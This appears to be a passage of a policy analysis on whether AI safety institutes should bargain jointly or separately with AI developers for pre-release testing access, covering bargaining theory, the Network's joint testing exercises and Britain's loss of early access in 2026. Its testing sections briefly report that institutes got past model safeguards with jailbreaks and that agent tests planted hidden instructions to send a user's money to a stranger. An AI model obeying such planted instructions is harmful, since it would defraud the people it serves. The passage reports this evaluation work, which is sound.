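Now suppose the institutes are substitutes, and testing by one alone is worth 6. If they bargain separately, each has to expect the other to reach a deal. The developer would still have testing worth 6 if one institute refused, so each institute's deal adds only 2, and an equal split gives each institute 1. If they bargain jointly, the developer can't fall back on either of them, so their joint deal adds the whole 8, and the institutes get 4 together.

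If the two institutes' tests are complements, testing by one alone might be worth only 2. Each separate deal then adds 6, and each institute gets 3, for a total of 6. Joint bargaining still gives them 4 together, 2 less than they would get separately.

| | Substitutes | Complements |
|---|---|---|
| Value of testing by one institute | 6 | 2 |
| Value of testing by both | 8 | 8 |
| Separate bargaining: institutes' share | 1 each, 2 together | 3 each, 6 together |
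| Joint bargaining: institutes' share | 4 together | 4 together |
| Developer's share, separate then joint | 6, then 4 | 2, then 4 |

In the complements case, the institutes lose by negotiating jointly because 4 of the 8 exists only if both take part (8 − 2 − 2). If they negotiate separately, each can threaten to destroy that 4, and each gets half of it. If they negotiate jointly, they can make the threat only once, so they get half of the 4 between them.

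Negotiating together raises the institutes' combined share if testing by one alone is worth more than 4, half the value of testing by both, and lowers it if testing by one alone is worth less.

The calculation probably exaggerates the effect because it assumes that each institute treats the other's deal as certain. *Modeling Bargaining Competition* (Froeb, Mares and Tschantz, 2019) criticises this common simplification for overstating the effects of mergers. The paper compares it with a method based on the Shapley value, which gives each party the average of what it adds across every order in which the parties could come together. *Bargaining, Mergers, and Technology Choice in Bilaterally Oligopolistic Industries* (Inderst and Wey, 2003) showed that a series of two-party negotiations can lead to the same division.

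By this method, two substitutes bargaining separately get about 1.7 each, or 3.3 together, and two complements get about 2.3 each, or 4.7 together. Joint bargaining still gives 4 in total, so it helps substitutes and hurts complements as before, but by about 0.7 instead of 2. An institute should therefore expect bargaining with a partner to change its position only modestly.

### Evidence from markets and experiments

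In this theory, size can help or hurt a buyer's bargaining position. Chipty and Snyder (1999), in *The Role Of Firm Size In Bilateral Bargaining*, applied the theory to cable television companies, which buy programmes from suppliers. A merger helps the buyers bargain if each additional buyer is worth less to the supplier than the one before, and hurts them if each is worth more. Advertising revenues suggested that each was worth more, so Chipty and Snyder concluded that cable companies merged to become more efficient, not to bargain better.

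Normann, Ruffle and Snyder (2003), in *Do Buyer-Size Discounts Depend on the Curvature of the Surplus Function?*, ran a more direct test with 72 paid participants. In each market, a seller could supply four units to three buyers, one of whom wanted two units and the others one each. In one version, the units cost the seller 0, 5, 15 and then 60 to produce. These rising costs made the buyers substitutes, because serving one used up the cheap units.

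The large buyer was predicted to pay 37.5 per unit and the small ones 60, a discount of almost 38 percent. Large buyers actually bid only 12 percent less on average, or 14 percent less among the bids that sellers accepted. When unit costs were constant or falling, large and small buyers bid almost the same.

The experiment is good evidence that size helps when buyers are substitutes, although it helps much less than the theory predicts. It is weaker evidence that joining forces hurts buyers who are complements. When falling costs made the buyers complements, large buyers were at no disadvantage. This doesn't refute the theory, which allows several outcomes in that case.

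Joint bargaining can also hurt the other side without helping the group. In *Decentralized or Collective Bargaining in a Strategy Experiment*, two players could face a third either separately or as a joint venture. The theory predicted they would stay separate, because only one of them stood to gain from joining, but many joined anyway. Their payoffs did not change significantly, while the third player's fell. Institutes should therefore judge a joint negotiation by the access they get, not by how strongly the developer objects.

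The result also depends on what the contract covers. In a companion paper, *Bilateral Monopolies and Incentives for Merger* (1988), Horn and Wolinsky studied suppliers that sell to competing firms. In *Upstream Horizontal Mergers, Bargaining, Vertical Contracts* (2005), Milliou and Petrakis found that such suppliers prefer to stay independent if they negotiate a fixed fee along with the unit price. Institutes negotiate many terms at once, so an agreement on one of them, such as a minimum window, could work differently from a full joint contract.

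### What makes institutes substitutes or complements

The values of 8, 6 and 2 are illustrative, and there appear to be no published estimates of the real values. An institute can still look for signs of which case it is in.

Institutes are substitutes if they run similar tests with similar skills, or if the developer mainly wants one respected government to say it has examined the model. They are complements if each needs the other's work to reach a useful result. For example, one might have intelligence about how a hostile group builds weapons, while the other has the laboratory expertise to turn that intelligence into a test. They would also be complements if a developer needed approval from both governments before a worldwide launch.

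AISI and CAISI can evidently be closer substitutes for one developer than for another. In OpenAI's account, CAISI worked on the security of an AI agent while AISI worked on safeguards against biological misuse, so neither could easily have replaced the other. But Anthropic had both institutes attack the same safety filters.

Institutes that do different work are not necessarily complements. In the earlier ten-day example, one institute working alone would find the flaw 40 percent of the time, and two that divided the tests would find it 80 percent of the time. If that chance is all the developer cares about, one institute is worth exactly half as much as two, and joint bargaining makes no difference. If both tested the same two areas, they would find the flaw 48 percent of the time. That would make them strong substitutes, and joint bargaining would triple their share, from 8 points to 24.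 But they would get 40 points by dividing the work, whether they bargained jointly or separately, so it makes no sense to duplicate tests to gain leverage.

Whether the institutes are substitutes or complements also depends on the burden of supporting them. If the developer's engineers are already overstretched before a launch, supporting a second institute is a greater burden than supporting the first, which makes the institutes more like substitutes. If the developer has already set up a secure connection and a helpful-only model for the first institute's tests, supporting the second is a smaller burden, which makes them more like complements.

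The number of institutes outside the group can matter as much as the number inside it. Suppose that testing by one institute is worth 6, by two 8, and by three 9, and that each deal splits the value it adds equally between the developer and the other side. If the institutes bargain separately, each gets 0.5. If two bargain together, the developer can still use the third, so a deal with the pair adds only 3 and the pair gets 1.5, or 0.75 each. If all three bargain together, they get 4.5, or 1.5 each. Most of the benefit comes from bringing in the last substitute. If that substitute is a private company or a nonprofit, it may never join, and a bloc of governments would then be weaker than its size suggests.

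Large groups of complementary institutes have a different problem. If three institutes were all essential and testing were worth 8 in total, each could claim 4, and no developer would agree to claims totalling 12. Normann and colleagues point out that when each buyer adds a lot of value at the margin, the prices they would pay may not cover the seller's costs, so someone has to pay more for the deal to go ahead. Several complementary institutes may therefore need to coordinate their demands just to reach a deal with the developer.

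### A home government that can veto the deal

The developer's home government can sometimes block an agreement that everyone else wants. The White House's request to review new models before AISI does shows that this risk is real. If the government refuses outright, there will be no agreement, whether the institutes bargain jointly or separately.

If the government is willing to trade its consent for something, it becomes another party to the bargain. Nash's rule extends to any number of parties, as Ray and Vohra (2025) note. If the developer, the home government and a bloc of two institutes are all essential to the deal, each would get a third of the 8, or about 2.7. For the bloc, that is a third less than the 4 it would have had without the government's veto.

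Under the Shapley value, joining still helps substitutes and hurts complements. If they bargained separately while facing the same veto, two substitutes would get a total of 2, and two complements would get a total of 3.3.

Pressure on the developer isn't enough when its home government can veto access. The institutes also need something that government wants, such as intelligence or help protecting its networks. They could invite its institute into the group, which might remove the veto but would give that government a say in what the group asks for. A developer that dislikes a request may welcome the veto, because it can blame the government for the refusal.

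Bargaining outcomes are even harder to predict in larger groups. Ray and Vohra say that economists lack a widely applicable account of how a group divides a gain when smaller coalitions inside it can block agreements. Ten institutes and several governments with vetoes would be such a group, so there is no formula for predicting what each would get.

### Members who want different things

Negotiating together can raise the institutes' combined gain but leave one of them worse off. Suppose that testing by both institutes is worth 8, while testing by the stronger one alone is worth 7 and by the weaker one alone 3. If they negotiate separately, the stronger institute gets 2.5 (half of 8 − 3) and the weaker one gets 0.5 (half of 8 − 7). If they negotiate together, they get 4 in total. An equal split would give the stronger institute only 2, less than it would get separately, but a split of 3 and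 1 would leave both better off. Joining therefore still makes sense if the institutes agree on the split first, and the stronger one should insist on that. If their tests are complements, no split can leave both better off, because the joint total is smaller than the sum of what they would get separately.

Upmann and Müller (2013), in *The Structure of Firm-Specific Labour Unions*, are more pessimistic about joint bargaining. They compared a joint union of two types of workers with two separate unions, and let each union negotiate pay and jobs at the same time. At least one group always did worse in the joint union, and sometimes both did, even when the two groups weren't complements. One reason is that a joint union asks for less because it considers how higher pay for one group leaves less for the other. In extreme cases it sacrificed one group's pay entirely to the other's. They link this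 to the recent breakaway of German pilots, doctors and train drivers from larger unions.

Institutes could run into the same problem if one cares most about a long window and another about publishing. A shared negotiator might trade the publication right for an extra week, and the result would look like a success on average. Each member should therefore name the terms the negotiator may not trade away. Every such term reduces the number of possible deals, so a group with very different priorities may do better to agree on a common minimum and negotiate the rest separately.

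A group's bargaining power can also depend on how many chances it has to make proposals. Vidal-Puga (2005), in *The Harsanyi paradox and the "right to talk" in bargaining among coalitions*, examined why people can do worse as a group than alone. One explanation is that parties who could each make proposals get only one turn between them after they join. In a three-player example where two players had private information that made it harder for them to cooperate, joining reduced their shares by about 1 percent. When the pair kept both chances to make proposals, joining raised their shares by almost 3 percent. The effect is small, but it takes little effort to let each institute put its own proposals to the developer instead of sending everything through one spokesperson.

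### A side offer to one member

A developer facing a bloc of institutes can try to break it up. Horn and Wolinsky also considered how a firm might intervene while its workers are deciding whether to organise, and the two-institute example shows why a developer would want to do the same.

In the substitutes example, each institute in the bloc gets 2 and the developer keeps 4. Suppose the developer offers one institute 2.5 to sign alone, and it accepts. The other institute then adds only 2 and has to settle for 1. The developer ends up with 4.5 (8 − 2.5 − 1), so both it and the institute that left are better off. Any offer between 2 and 3 would benefit them both at the expense of the institute left behind. The offer might be a few extra days or first access to the next model.

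Joint bargaining therefore keeps its advantage only if the members can commit to staying together. Each member could, for example, insist on a matching clause, which requires the developer to give every member any better terms it gives to one. If the developer offered one member 2.5, it would then have to give the members 5 in total and would keep only 3, so it would have no reason to make the offer. The clause works only if the members can see each other's agreements, which confidentiality terms may prevent.

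This tactic doesn't work against complements, but that doesn't benefit them. If one institute signed alone, the other could still demand 3, so the developer would lose by offering anything the first would accept. The developer would prefer to keep the bloc together, because the bloc asks for less than the institutes would separately. A developer that encourages two institutes to negotiate jointly may simply want to save time, but the institutes should check whether they are complements before they agree.

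### Institutes that want information rather than money

In the bargaining models, the parties divide something like money, whereas an institute mainly wants to learn about the AI model. Some of what it wants does the developer little harm or even helps it. Anthropic found that deeper access let government testers find more sophisticated vulnerabilities, which the company could then fix. On such terms the two sides' interests partly align, and a clear technical explanation may achieve more than negotiating together with other institutes. Bargaining power matters most for terms on which the two sides' interests conflict, such as delaying a launch or publishing a bad result.

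An institute's interest in the test reduces the concessions it can expect, as the single-institute example showed, but it doesn't change whether bargaining jointly helps. Suppose each of the two institutes values its own testing at 1. If they are substitutes, they would get concessions worth a total of 1 by bargaining separately and 3 by bargaining jointly. Both figures are 1 lower than before, so the advantage of bargaining jointly is still 2. If they are complements, they would get 5 separately and 3 jointly, so bargaining jointly still leaves them 2 worse off.

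The exact numbers are less reliable here because many terms, such as permission to publish, are hard to divide. Days of access are easier, since a developer can offer six instead of ten.

Institutes can also share information without using it up, unlike money. An institute that expects to read its partner's report loses less by walking away, so its threat to refuse a bad offer is more believable. But it has less reason to put time and goodwill into the negotiation, and if both institutes think this way, neither will press the developer very hard. They can reduce the problem by agreeing beforehand who will test what, and by sharing full results only with a partner that has done its part.

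## Testing jointly while negotiating separately

AI safety institutes have much more experience testing together than negotiating together. The Network's members ran three joint exercises between November 2024 and July 2025, and in late 2024 the British and American institutes also tested two unreleased models together. A test is better evidence about access if the institutes needed a developer's permission to run the model.

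### The November 2024 pilot

The American, British and Singaporean institutes led the first exercise in the weeks before the Network's launch in San Francisco. They chose Llama-3.1 405B, an open-weight model they could download, so they didn't need permission from its developer, Meta.

The institutes used public benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. GSM8K contains school maths problems. SQuAD2.0 tests reading comprehension and includes questions whose answers aren't in the text, to see whether the model makes something up. The institutes knew that leading models had probably mastered both, but they wanted to learn how to test together, and in particular what would make their results differ.

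On GSM8K, the US institute measured 96.4 percent, the British institute 94.8 and the Singaporean institute 89.9. All three showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, and the American and Singaporean teams used the same examples. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) reported that the teams compared their code and logs and traced the gap to how their software picked out the model's answer and how much text they let the model write. Correcting these differences raised Singapore's score to 96.2 percent.

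On SQuAD2.0, the US institute scored the model at 82.7 out of 100, Singapore at 77.5 and Britain at 73.3. This time the scores differed mainly because the US team asked the model to reason before answering and spent longer refining its instructions, while the other two teams gave it basic instructions.

The US institute ran a third benchmark in 14 languages. The model did far better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili, and members concluded that native speakers could make such tests fairer.

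### The multilingual exercise of February 2025

The second exercise put that idea into practice. Singapore and Japan led a strand on whether safeguards work as well in other languages as in English, and Britain led one on cyber attacks. The institutes again tested models they could download, Mistral Large and Gemma 2.

Members translated more than 6,000 prompts from English into nine languages, including French, Japanese, Kiswahili and Telugu. Some were requests for help with crimes, privacy violations or copyright infringement, and others were attempted jailbreaks. Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages and had another AI model grade the responses. Speakers of each language at the institutes then checked the grades. Japan and Australia reran the Japanese and Mandarin tests on their own systems to see whether the computing set-up affected the results.

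In *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), human reviewers judged 85.1 percent of one model's responses acceptable and 73.7 percent of the other's. Safeguards were usually a little weaker outside English, and protection against jailbreaks was the weakest. These figures come from one run per language, and in most languages only a few people checked the grades, so small differences between languages mean little.

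In checks, the AI grader disagreed with human reviewers on more than 5 percent of responses in six of the ten languages, and on 18.9 percent in Japanese. The most common reason was that the grader missed harmful advice in responses that began with a warning.

Local reviewers also found faults in the questions. Canada's institute pointed out that a prompt about infringing the copyright of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* made no sense under Canadian law, because the copyright there had expired in 2016.

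In the cyber strand, Britain ran Mistral Large on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges, and on a benchmark that France had developed for its own use. Japan and South Korea translated the tests to see whether the model's hacking ability depended on the language. This time the institutes agreed on instructions and software at the start. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) reports that this made reviews faster than in the pilot.

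### The July 2025 exercise on AI agents

The third exercise tested AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks. Singapore led a strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, which used 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were openly harmful, such as finding a fake passport. Others were harmless requests that contained a trap, such as a file with hidden instructions to send the user's money to a stranger.

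*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the closed-weight model behaved acceptably in about 46 percent of tasks on average and the open-weight model in about 23 percent. These rates are much lower than in the February exercise, but they don't measure safety alone, because an agent also failed if it couldn't complete a harmless task. In English, this happened in about 30 percent of harmless tasks. AI graders were also less reliable, disagreeing with humans in 15 to 41 percent of cases, depending on the grader and the language.

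In the cyber strand, the British and Australian institutes and the EU's AI Office ran two open-weight models on Cybench and on 79 easier challenges called Intercode. They varied the models' instructions, tools, computing budget and temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's answers are. Most of these changes made little difference. The choice of benchmark mattered most. The models solved more than half of the Intercode challenges but only about a tenth of Cybench.

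Canada, Kenya and South Korea helped analyse the results. The institutes read records of the attempts and found that errors in the test had caused some of the failures. In one challenge, the agent was told to open "encrypt.txt" when the file was really called "encrypt.py", and this mistake alone caused four of ten attempts to fail.

The US institute took no part in the testing, although the others used a version of Cybench it had built. The Network published the results at a meeting in Vancouver, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). The Australian government (2025) reported that American representatives did attend that meeting.

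### Who could run the models

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined what each member did in the three exercises and found no later exercise as of October 2026.

| Exercise | Models | Route to the models | Who ran them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, November 2024 | Llama-3.1 405B | Download | US, UK, Singapore |
| Languages, February 2025 | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 | Download | Singapore, with Japan and Australia each repeating one language |
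| Cyber, February 2025 | Mistral Large | Download | UK |
| Leaks and fraud, July 2025 | One closed and one open model, both unnamed | Online service for the closed model, download for the open one | Singapore, with variations by France and South Korea |
| Cyber, July 2025 | Two unnamed open models | Download | UK, Australia, AI Office |

The institutes could download every model in the July exercise except the closed one, which they must have used through a service controlled by its developer or a cloud company. Seah and colleagues do not name that model or describe any special terms of access. South Korea ran it five times at each of 11 temperature settings, which an ordinary paying customer could also have done. The exercise is therefore poor evidence that a group of institutes can persuade a developer to grant early access.

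There is no record that Kenya or Canada ran a model in any of the exercises. Kenya wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation for the July exercise, but Singapore ran them and designed the grading rules. Adan and colleagues argue that contributing tasks gives an institute little independence if others control the testing. They recommend that every participant get direct access to the models and lead at least one part of the work.

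Canada is wealthy, so money can't fully explain its role. The records don't show whether either institute wanted to do more. Developers probably didn't refuse them access, because nearly all the models were free to download. With an unreleased model, Kenya and Canada would have depended more on the lead institutes, because they couldn't have checked the results later on their own copy.

### The joint tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1

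The British and American institutes went further and tested models before release. Their cooperation began with a memorandum that the two governments agreed on 1 April 2024. According to the UK government's summary, *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), the institutes planned to develop a shared approach to evaluations, explore staff exchanges and carry out at least one joint test of a publicly accessible model. They would also share information where laws and contracts allowed.

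The summary contains no plan to negotiate jointly with developers. Its reference to contracts means an agreement with a developer could limit what one institute tells the other.

Each institute appears to have obtained access separately. According to Jackson, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said the British institute had tested the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in June 2024. The US institute did not sign its own memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI until that August.

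Both institutes tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before Anthropic released it on 22 October. The technical report by US AISI and UK AISI (2024), as the institutes were then known, doesn't say who arranged access, but it mentions "their agreements with leading AI companies", which is consistent with each institute using its own agreement.

The institutes also did most of the testing separately, but they worked together on methods and on interpreting the results. MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes' first 'joint' test results* (2024) called this "parallel" testing. The institutes gave Anthropic their initial findings before the release and published a report four weeks after it.

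They repeated the arrangement with OpenAI's o1, which came out on 5 December 2024. Both tests covered biology, cyber attacks and software development, and the Sonnet test also covered safeguards. Specialists from other US agencies, including the National Security Agency, helped the American team with o1.

The cyber results show why two testers can be useful. The US institute used the 40 public challenges in Cybench, while the British institute used 47 challenges, 32 of them private. The British figures below are for tasks at the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice", someone with one to three years' professional experience.

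| Model | Institute | Tasks solved | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | US | 32.5% | 35% |
| Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | UK | 36% | 29% |
| o1 | US | 45% | 35% |
| o1 | UK | 36% | 46% |

The two institutes disagreed both times about whether the new model was ahead. The Americans placed the upgraded Sonnet slightly behind the best older model, while the British placed it in front. For o1, the Americans placed the new model in front and the British placed it behind. US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* warns that small gaps may be within the margin of error. The British o1 test had only 13 apprentice-level tasks, so each task counted for almost eight percentage points. The American result for o1 is somewhat stronger, because o1 solved every challenge that any comparison model solved, plus three cryptography challenges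 that none of them did.

US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* reports that both institutes got past the model's safeguards. The American institute did so in most cases with publicly known jailbreaks, and the British institute did so routinely with a mixture of public and private ones. Because the two teams used partly different methods, it is much harder to blame the shared result on a faulty test.

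The US institute reported that in biology, Sonnet was about as capable as the comparison models and usually well below human experts, although it sometimes beat the experts when it could use specialist software. The British institute withheld its biology results for both models, so outsiders can't tell whether the two teams agreed.

Access before release was also limited. The institutes received an early version of o1 that had trouble using tools and lacked some of the safeguards planned for the public version. They had to adapt their software to work around the faults, and they warned that a better-optimised version might score higher (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). OpenAI mentioned the tests in its system card but left out the results. The public learned the results only because the institutes were able to publish them independently, 13 days after the release.

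### British and American testing after 2024

The two institutes continued to test the same companies' models in 2025. Before release, they examined several versions of Anthropic's safety filters on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, under what Anthropic calls its "respective agreements" with them. Both later had early access to Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. For OpenAI, they worked on different problems in 2025.

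The institutes do not appear to have published another joint report on an unreleased model, though they may have worked together under confidentiality terms that prevent them from saying so. Kimi K3, which they assessed jointly in July 2026, was already public. The White House later asked to review new American models first, which made it uncertain whether the institutes could test those models at the same time.

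Other institutes have also worked in pairs. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, from the Korea and Singapore AISIs, describes a joint test of whether agents leak sensitive data while doing customer service and office work. Two institutes with a shared interest can evidently test together without waiting for the whole Network.

### Testing once and sharing the results

If several institutes want to test the same model, one of them could run the tests and send the results to the others. This would save the developer a lot of work. If all ten members of the Network had asked for the weekly meetings that AISI had with OpenAI in 2025, the company would have had about ten a week. Smaller institutes would benefit too, since they could learn about a model without hiring a full team of testers.

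Scale AI, a company that provides data and testing to AI developers, has proposed a commercial version of this idea. It agreed to develop new tests with the US institute. Developers could then test a model once with Scale and, if they wished, share the results with the institutes in the Network. Scale argues that governments would otherwise have to build their own expensive testing operations, but it is not a neutral judge of the savings because it would profit from the arrangement.

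The plan's weakness is that the developer decides whether to share its test results. A developer with a worrying result could keep it from every government, whereas an institute that tests the model itself would already know. Governments could avoid this by having one institute test the model under an agreement that lets it send the findings to named partners. But if the developer refused that institute access, none of the partners would receive findings.

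There is little public evidence that developers object to dealing with two institutes. Clark welcomed the American agreement in 2024 and said the work would build on the earlier British test. Anthropic later had both institutes attack the same filters, although it could have asked only one. But companies have reason to sound cooperative in public, and dealing with two institutes is much less of a burden than dealing with ten.

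### What a second test adds

The pilot shows the danger of relying on one tester. Before the correction, Singapore's result implied that the model got about 10 percent of the maths problems wrong, when the true figure was about 4 percent. In a test of hacking or biology, the same kind of error would make a dangerous model look safer than it was. Singapore's team might have found the problem by itself, because others had published scores for the same benchmark. An institute running private tests on an unreleased model has no such scores, so a partner's result may be the only sign of a mistake.

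A second team can also get better performance from the model. On SQuAD2.0, the US institute's score was more than nine points above Britain's because its team had worked harder on the instructions it gave the model. Nobody had made an error. An institute that wants to know the most harm a model could do should generally give more weight to the higher score, since a determined attacker would also keep trying different instructions.

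Repeating a test is less useful when the second team changes only the technical settings. In the July exercise, South Korea found no significant effect from changing the closed model's temperature. The cyber teams found that running each task ten times instead of five hardly reduced the uncertainty. A partner with a few days of access would learn more by using its own tasks or instructions than by rerunning the first team's tests.

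A second institute can do some checks without access to the model. In February 2025, institutes that had never run the models found many of the AI grader's mistakes by reading responses that Singapore had collected. A partner could do the same with an unreleased model if the first institute had permission to share its records. The developer wouldn't need to set up another connection or support another team. Reading the records can catch wrong grades and broken tasks, but it may not reveal that better instructions would have drawn out a dangerous ability.

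Developers may still be reluctant to let institutes share full records, because these can contain dangerous answers and details of the safeguards. The Network's 2026 papers on evaluation practice offer a partial solution. The AI Security Institute reports that Canada's institute advises evaluators to publish a test's purpose and method even when they withhold sensitive data. A partner could then judge the quality of the test without seeing the questions. The Network's best-practice guide also covers what to log, which would make shared records easier to use.

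When time and access are limited, France's institute recommends that evaluators first identify the decision their work will inform, then start with light tests to see whether deeper ones are worthwhile. Two institutes could use this approach to decide which results need a second test. For example, if a government will delay a launch only over biological risks, both institutes should run the biology tests and divide the rest. None of these papers gives an institute a right to its partner's results, so it still needs the developer's permission to see them.

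### Evidence about joint bargaining

Joint testing provides almost no direct evidence about whether institutes get better access by bargaining together. Almost all the models used in the Network's exercises were free to download. For Sonnet and o1, the institutes seem to have relied on separate agreements, and there is no comparable case in which they negotiated as one party.

These two cases show that separate bargaining can work when developers are willing. The US institute tested the upgraded Sonnet within two months of signing its agreement with Anthropic, and the two institutes coordinated their work without a shared contract. But the tests don't show what happens when a developer refuses or its home government intervenes.

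Joint bargaining gives institutes the most leverage when they are substitutes. In 2024 the American and British institutes both tested each model's ability to carry out cyber attacks and develop software, so OpenAI or Anthropic could have got much of what it wanted from either one. But the American team had help from intelligence and security agencies, and the British team had private tasks that the Americans did not use. Judging from this indirect evidence, the institutes were probably partial substitutes, which would have given them a modest reason to bargain together.

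Successful joint testing could also make a bloc look stronger than it is. The July 2025 exercise went ahead without the US institute because the others could run the models themselves. Losing the US institute could matter far more in a negotiation over an unreleased American model, since the developer could offer that institute a separate deal.

The institutes could bargain jointly in a limited way by agreeing that each will insist on the right to share results and test records with the other before a model's release. The 2024 memorandum leaves this right to each institute's contracts, so joint testing already depends on it. Asking for it would not delay a launch, and each institute would keep its own agreement if the other's broke down. The case for a full bloc would be stronger if a developer turned down one institute and then accepted the same terms when two asked together.

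## Negotiating alone: how Britain lost and regained early access

Britain has negotiated with AI developers on its own since 2023. In September 2026 it lost early access to at least one important model, and in October it announced that its access would continue. The episode shows how separate bargaining works when a developer refuses access and the developer's home government has an opinion on the decision.

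### The Bletchley promises

AISI's access began with a promise that several governments obtained together. At the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, Britain, the United States, the EU and others agreed with leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, to cooperate on testing new models before and after release. The agreement was voluntary, set no access window and did not specify which models developers should share or with which governments.

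By the following spring, it was disputed whether the companies were keeping their word. In April 2024 Politico reported, in *Rishi Sunak promised to make AI safe. Big Tech's not playing ball*, that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not yet let the British institute test a model before release. Google DeepMind had allowed some early testing. Anthropic's Jack Clark told Politico that pre-deployment testing was a nice idea but very hard to put into practice. Nick Clegg, then a senior Meta executive, objected to companies facing different demands in every country and said Meta's main relationship was with the American institute.

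Anthropic let the British institute test Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release that June, and OpenAI did the same with o1 in December. Those two companies now appear to have been slow to give access rather than to have broken a promise.

The Bletchley agreement counts against joint positions. Many governments supported it, but they had not agreed on specific terms, so a developer could delay without clearly breaking its word. Clegg's complaint suggests that some developers would welcome a single request from all the institutes, and that Meta would have wanted that request to come from the Americans.

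### How AISI earned its access

AISI had good connections from the start. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), the institute grew out of a 2023 meeting in Downing Street between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sunak recalled that the pace of development surprised even the three executives.

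AISI kept its access by running tests that developers and governments found useful. In April 2026 it published an evaluation of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking skills. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish AISI's 32-step simulated network attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. A month later AISI had a newer version, which finished the attack in six of ten attempts. It also completed a second simulated attack that no model had completed before (Shah 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*).

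This work also interested other governments. Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, said that many countries wanted to learn from AISI, and that Britain would work on AI security with "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada (Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026)). Britain therefore had potential partners five months before it lost access, but there is no public sign that it asked them to negotiate with developers alongside it.

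AISI has been careful not to look like a regulator. In October 2026 it wrote that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements" for developers and wanted to contribute its expertise to an industry-wide effort. This approach probably makes companies more willing to share sensitive material, but it also leaves AISI with no other way to get access if a company stops cooperating. In *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, oliritchie urged the new government to deliver the binding rules that Labour's 2024 election manifesto promised for the few companies building the most powerful models.

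### The US restrictions of June and July 2026

In June 2026 Anthropic released two new models, Fable 5 for general use and Mythos 5 for approved users. Both use the same underlying model, but Anthropic lifted some of Mythos 5's safeguards so that vetted experts could use it for cyber defence. On 12 June the US government, citing national security, issued an export-control order that forced Anthropic to disable both models for all users. About two weeks later the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a limited group of trusted American organisations, according to *US clears limited return of Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model* (Nordqvist, 2026). It lifted the controls on Fable 5 in July.

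Anthropic had to negotiate with its own government to get this far. Its co-founder Tom Brown met Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and other senior officials, according to unnamed people cited by Fortune (2026). Officials reportedly told the company that they would lift the restrictions once it addressed their security concerns. Anthropic had filed confidentially to go public only weeks before, so it had a strong reason to avoid another order. That pressure may have limited how freely it made its later decisions about AISI.

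Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) observed that the US government was now regulating powerful AI in a way it had indicated it would not. OpenAI had also come under pressure and limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 models.

In mid-July CNBC reported in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) that the administration had begun to dictate which companies and organisations could use the newest models. Anthropic and OpenAI had previously chosen the members of their cyber-defence programmes, Project Glasswing and Daybreak. The report relied on two unnamed sources, and a White House official denied that the government approves private companies' releases. Constantin (2026) noted in *The White House is now deciding who gets access* that companies' participation was officially voluntary.

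None of this stopped AISI from testing Mythos 5. Anthropic said AISI had examined the model's safeguards before launch, and AISI was using it in cyber tests in late July. The US government could evidently restrict a model's foreign customers without cutting off British testers. A joint protest from other institutes would have achieved little for Britain at that stage, though it might have helped institutes that had no access.

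### Mythos 5.1 goes out without a British test

On 1 September Anthropic released Fable 5.1 to the public and Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). About a week later the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had not let AISI test Mythos 5.1 before its release, although comparable American organisations had access. The newspaper said this was the first time a developer had withheld a major model from AISI before launch.

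AISI could still use Fable 5.1 like any other customer. Ticong explains that Fable 5.1 uses the same underlying model as Mythos 5.1 but blocks some of the sensitive work that Mythos 5.1 allows. AISI could therefore examine the public safeguards, but it would have struggled to measure what the model could do without them.

AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged on the record that the institute lacked access. Anthropic said in its announcement that Mythos 5.1 was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and that it was coordinating with the US government to expand access to foreign partners (quoted in Stan, 2026, *White House asks OpenAI and Anthropic to hold AI models*). The reports of alarm in Whitehall, and of fears that American companies were becoming protectionist, came from unnamed people.

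The British government avoided criticising Anthropic in public. When an opposition leader raised the report in Parliament on 9 September, Prime Minister Andy Burnham agreed that AI posed risks to national security and said he had given the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, a seat at the Cabinet table. The Cabinet Office stressed that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release only the week before (AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*). A public row could have lost Britain the goodwill it still had with both companies.

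### The White House request

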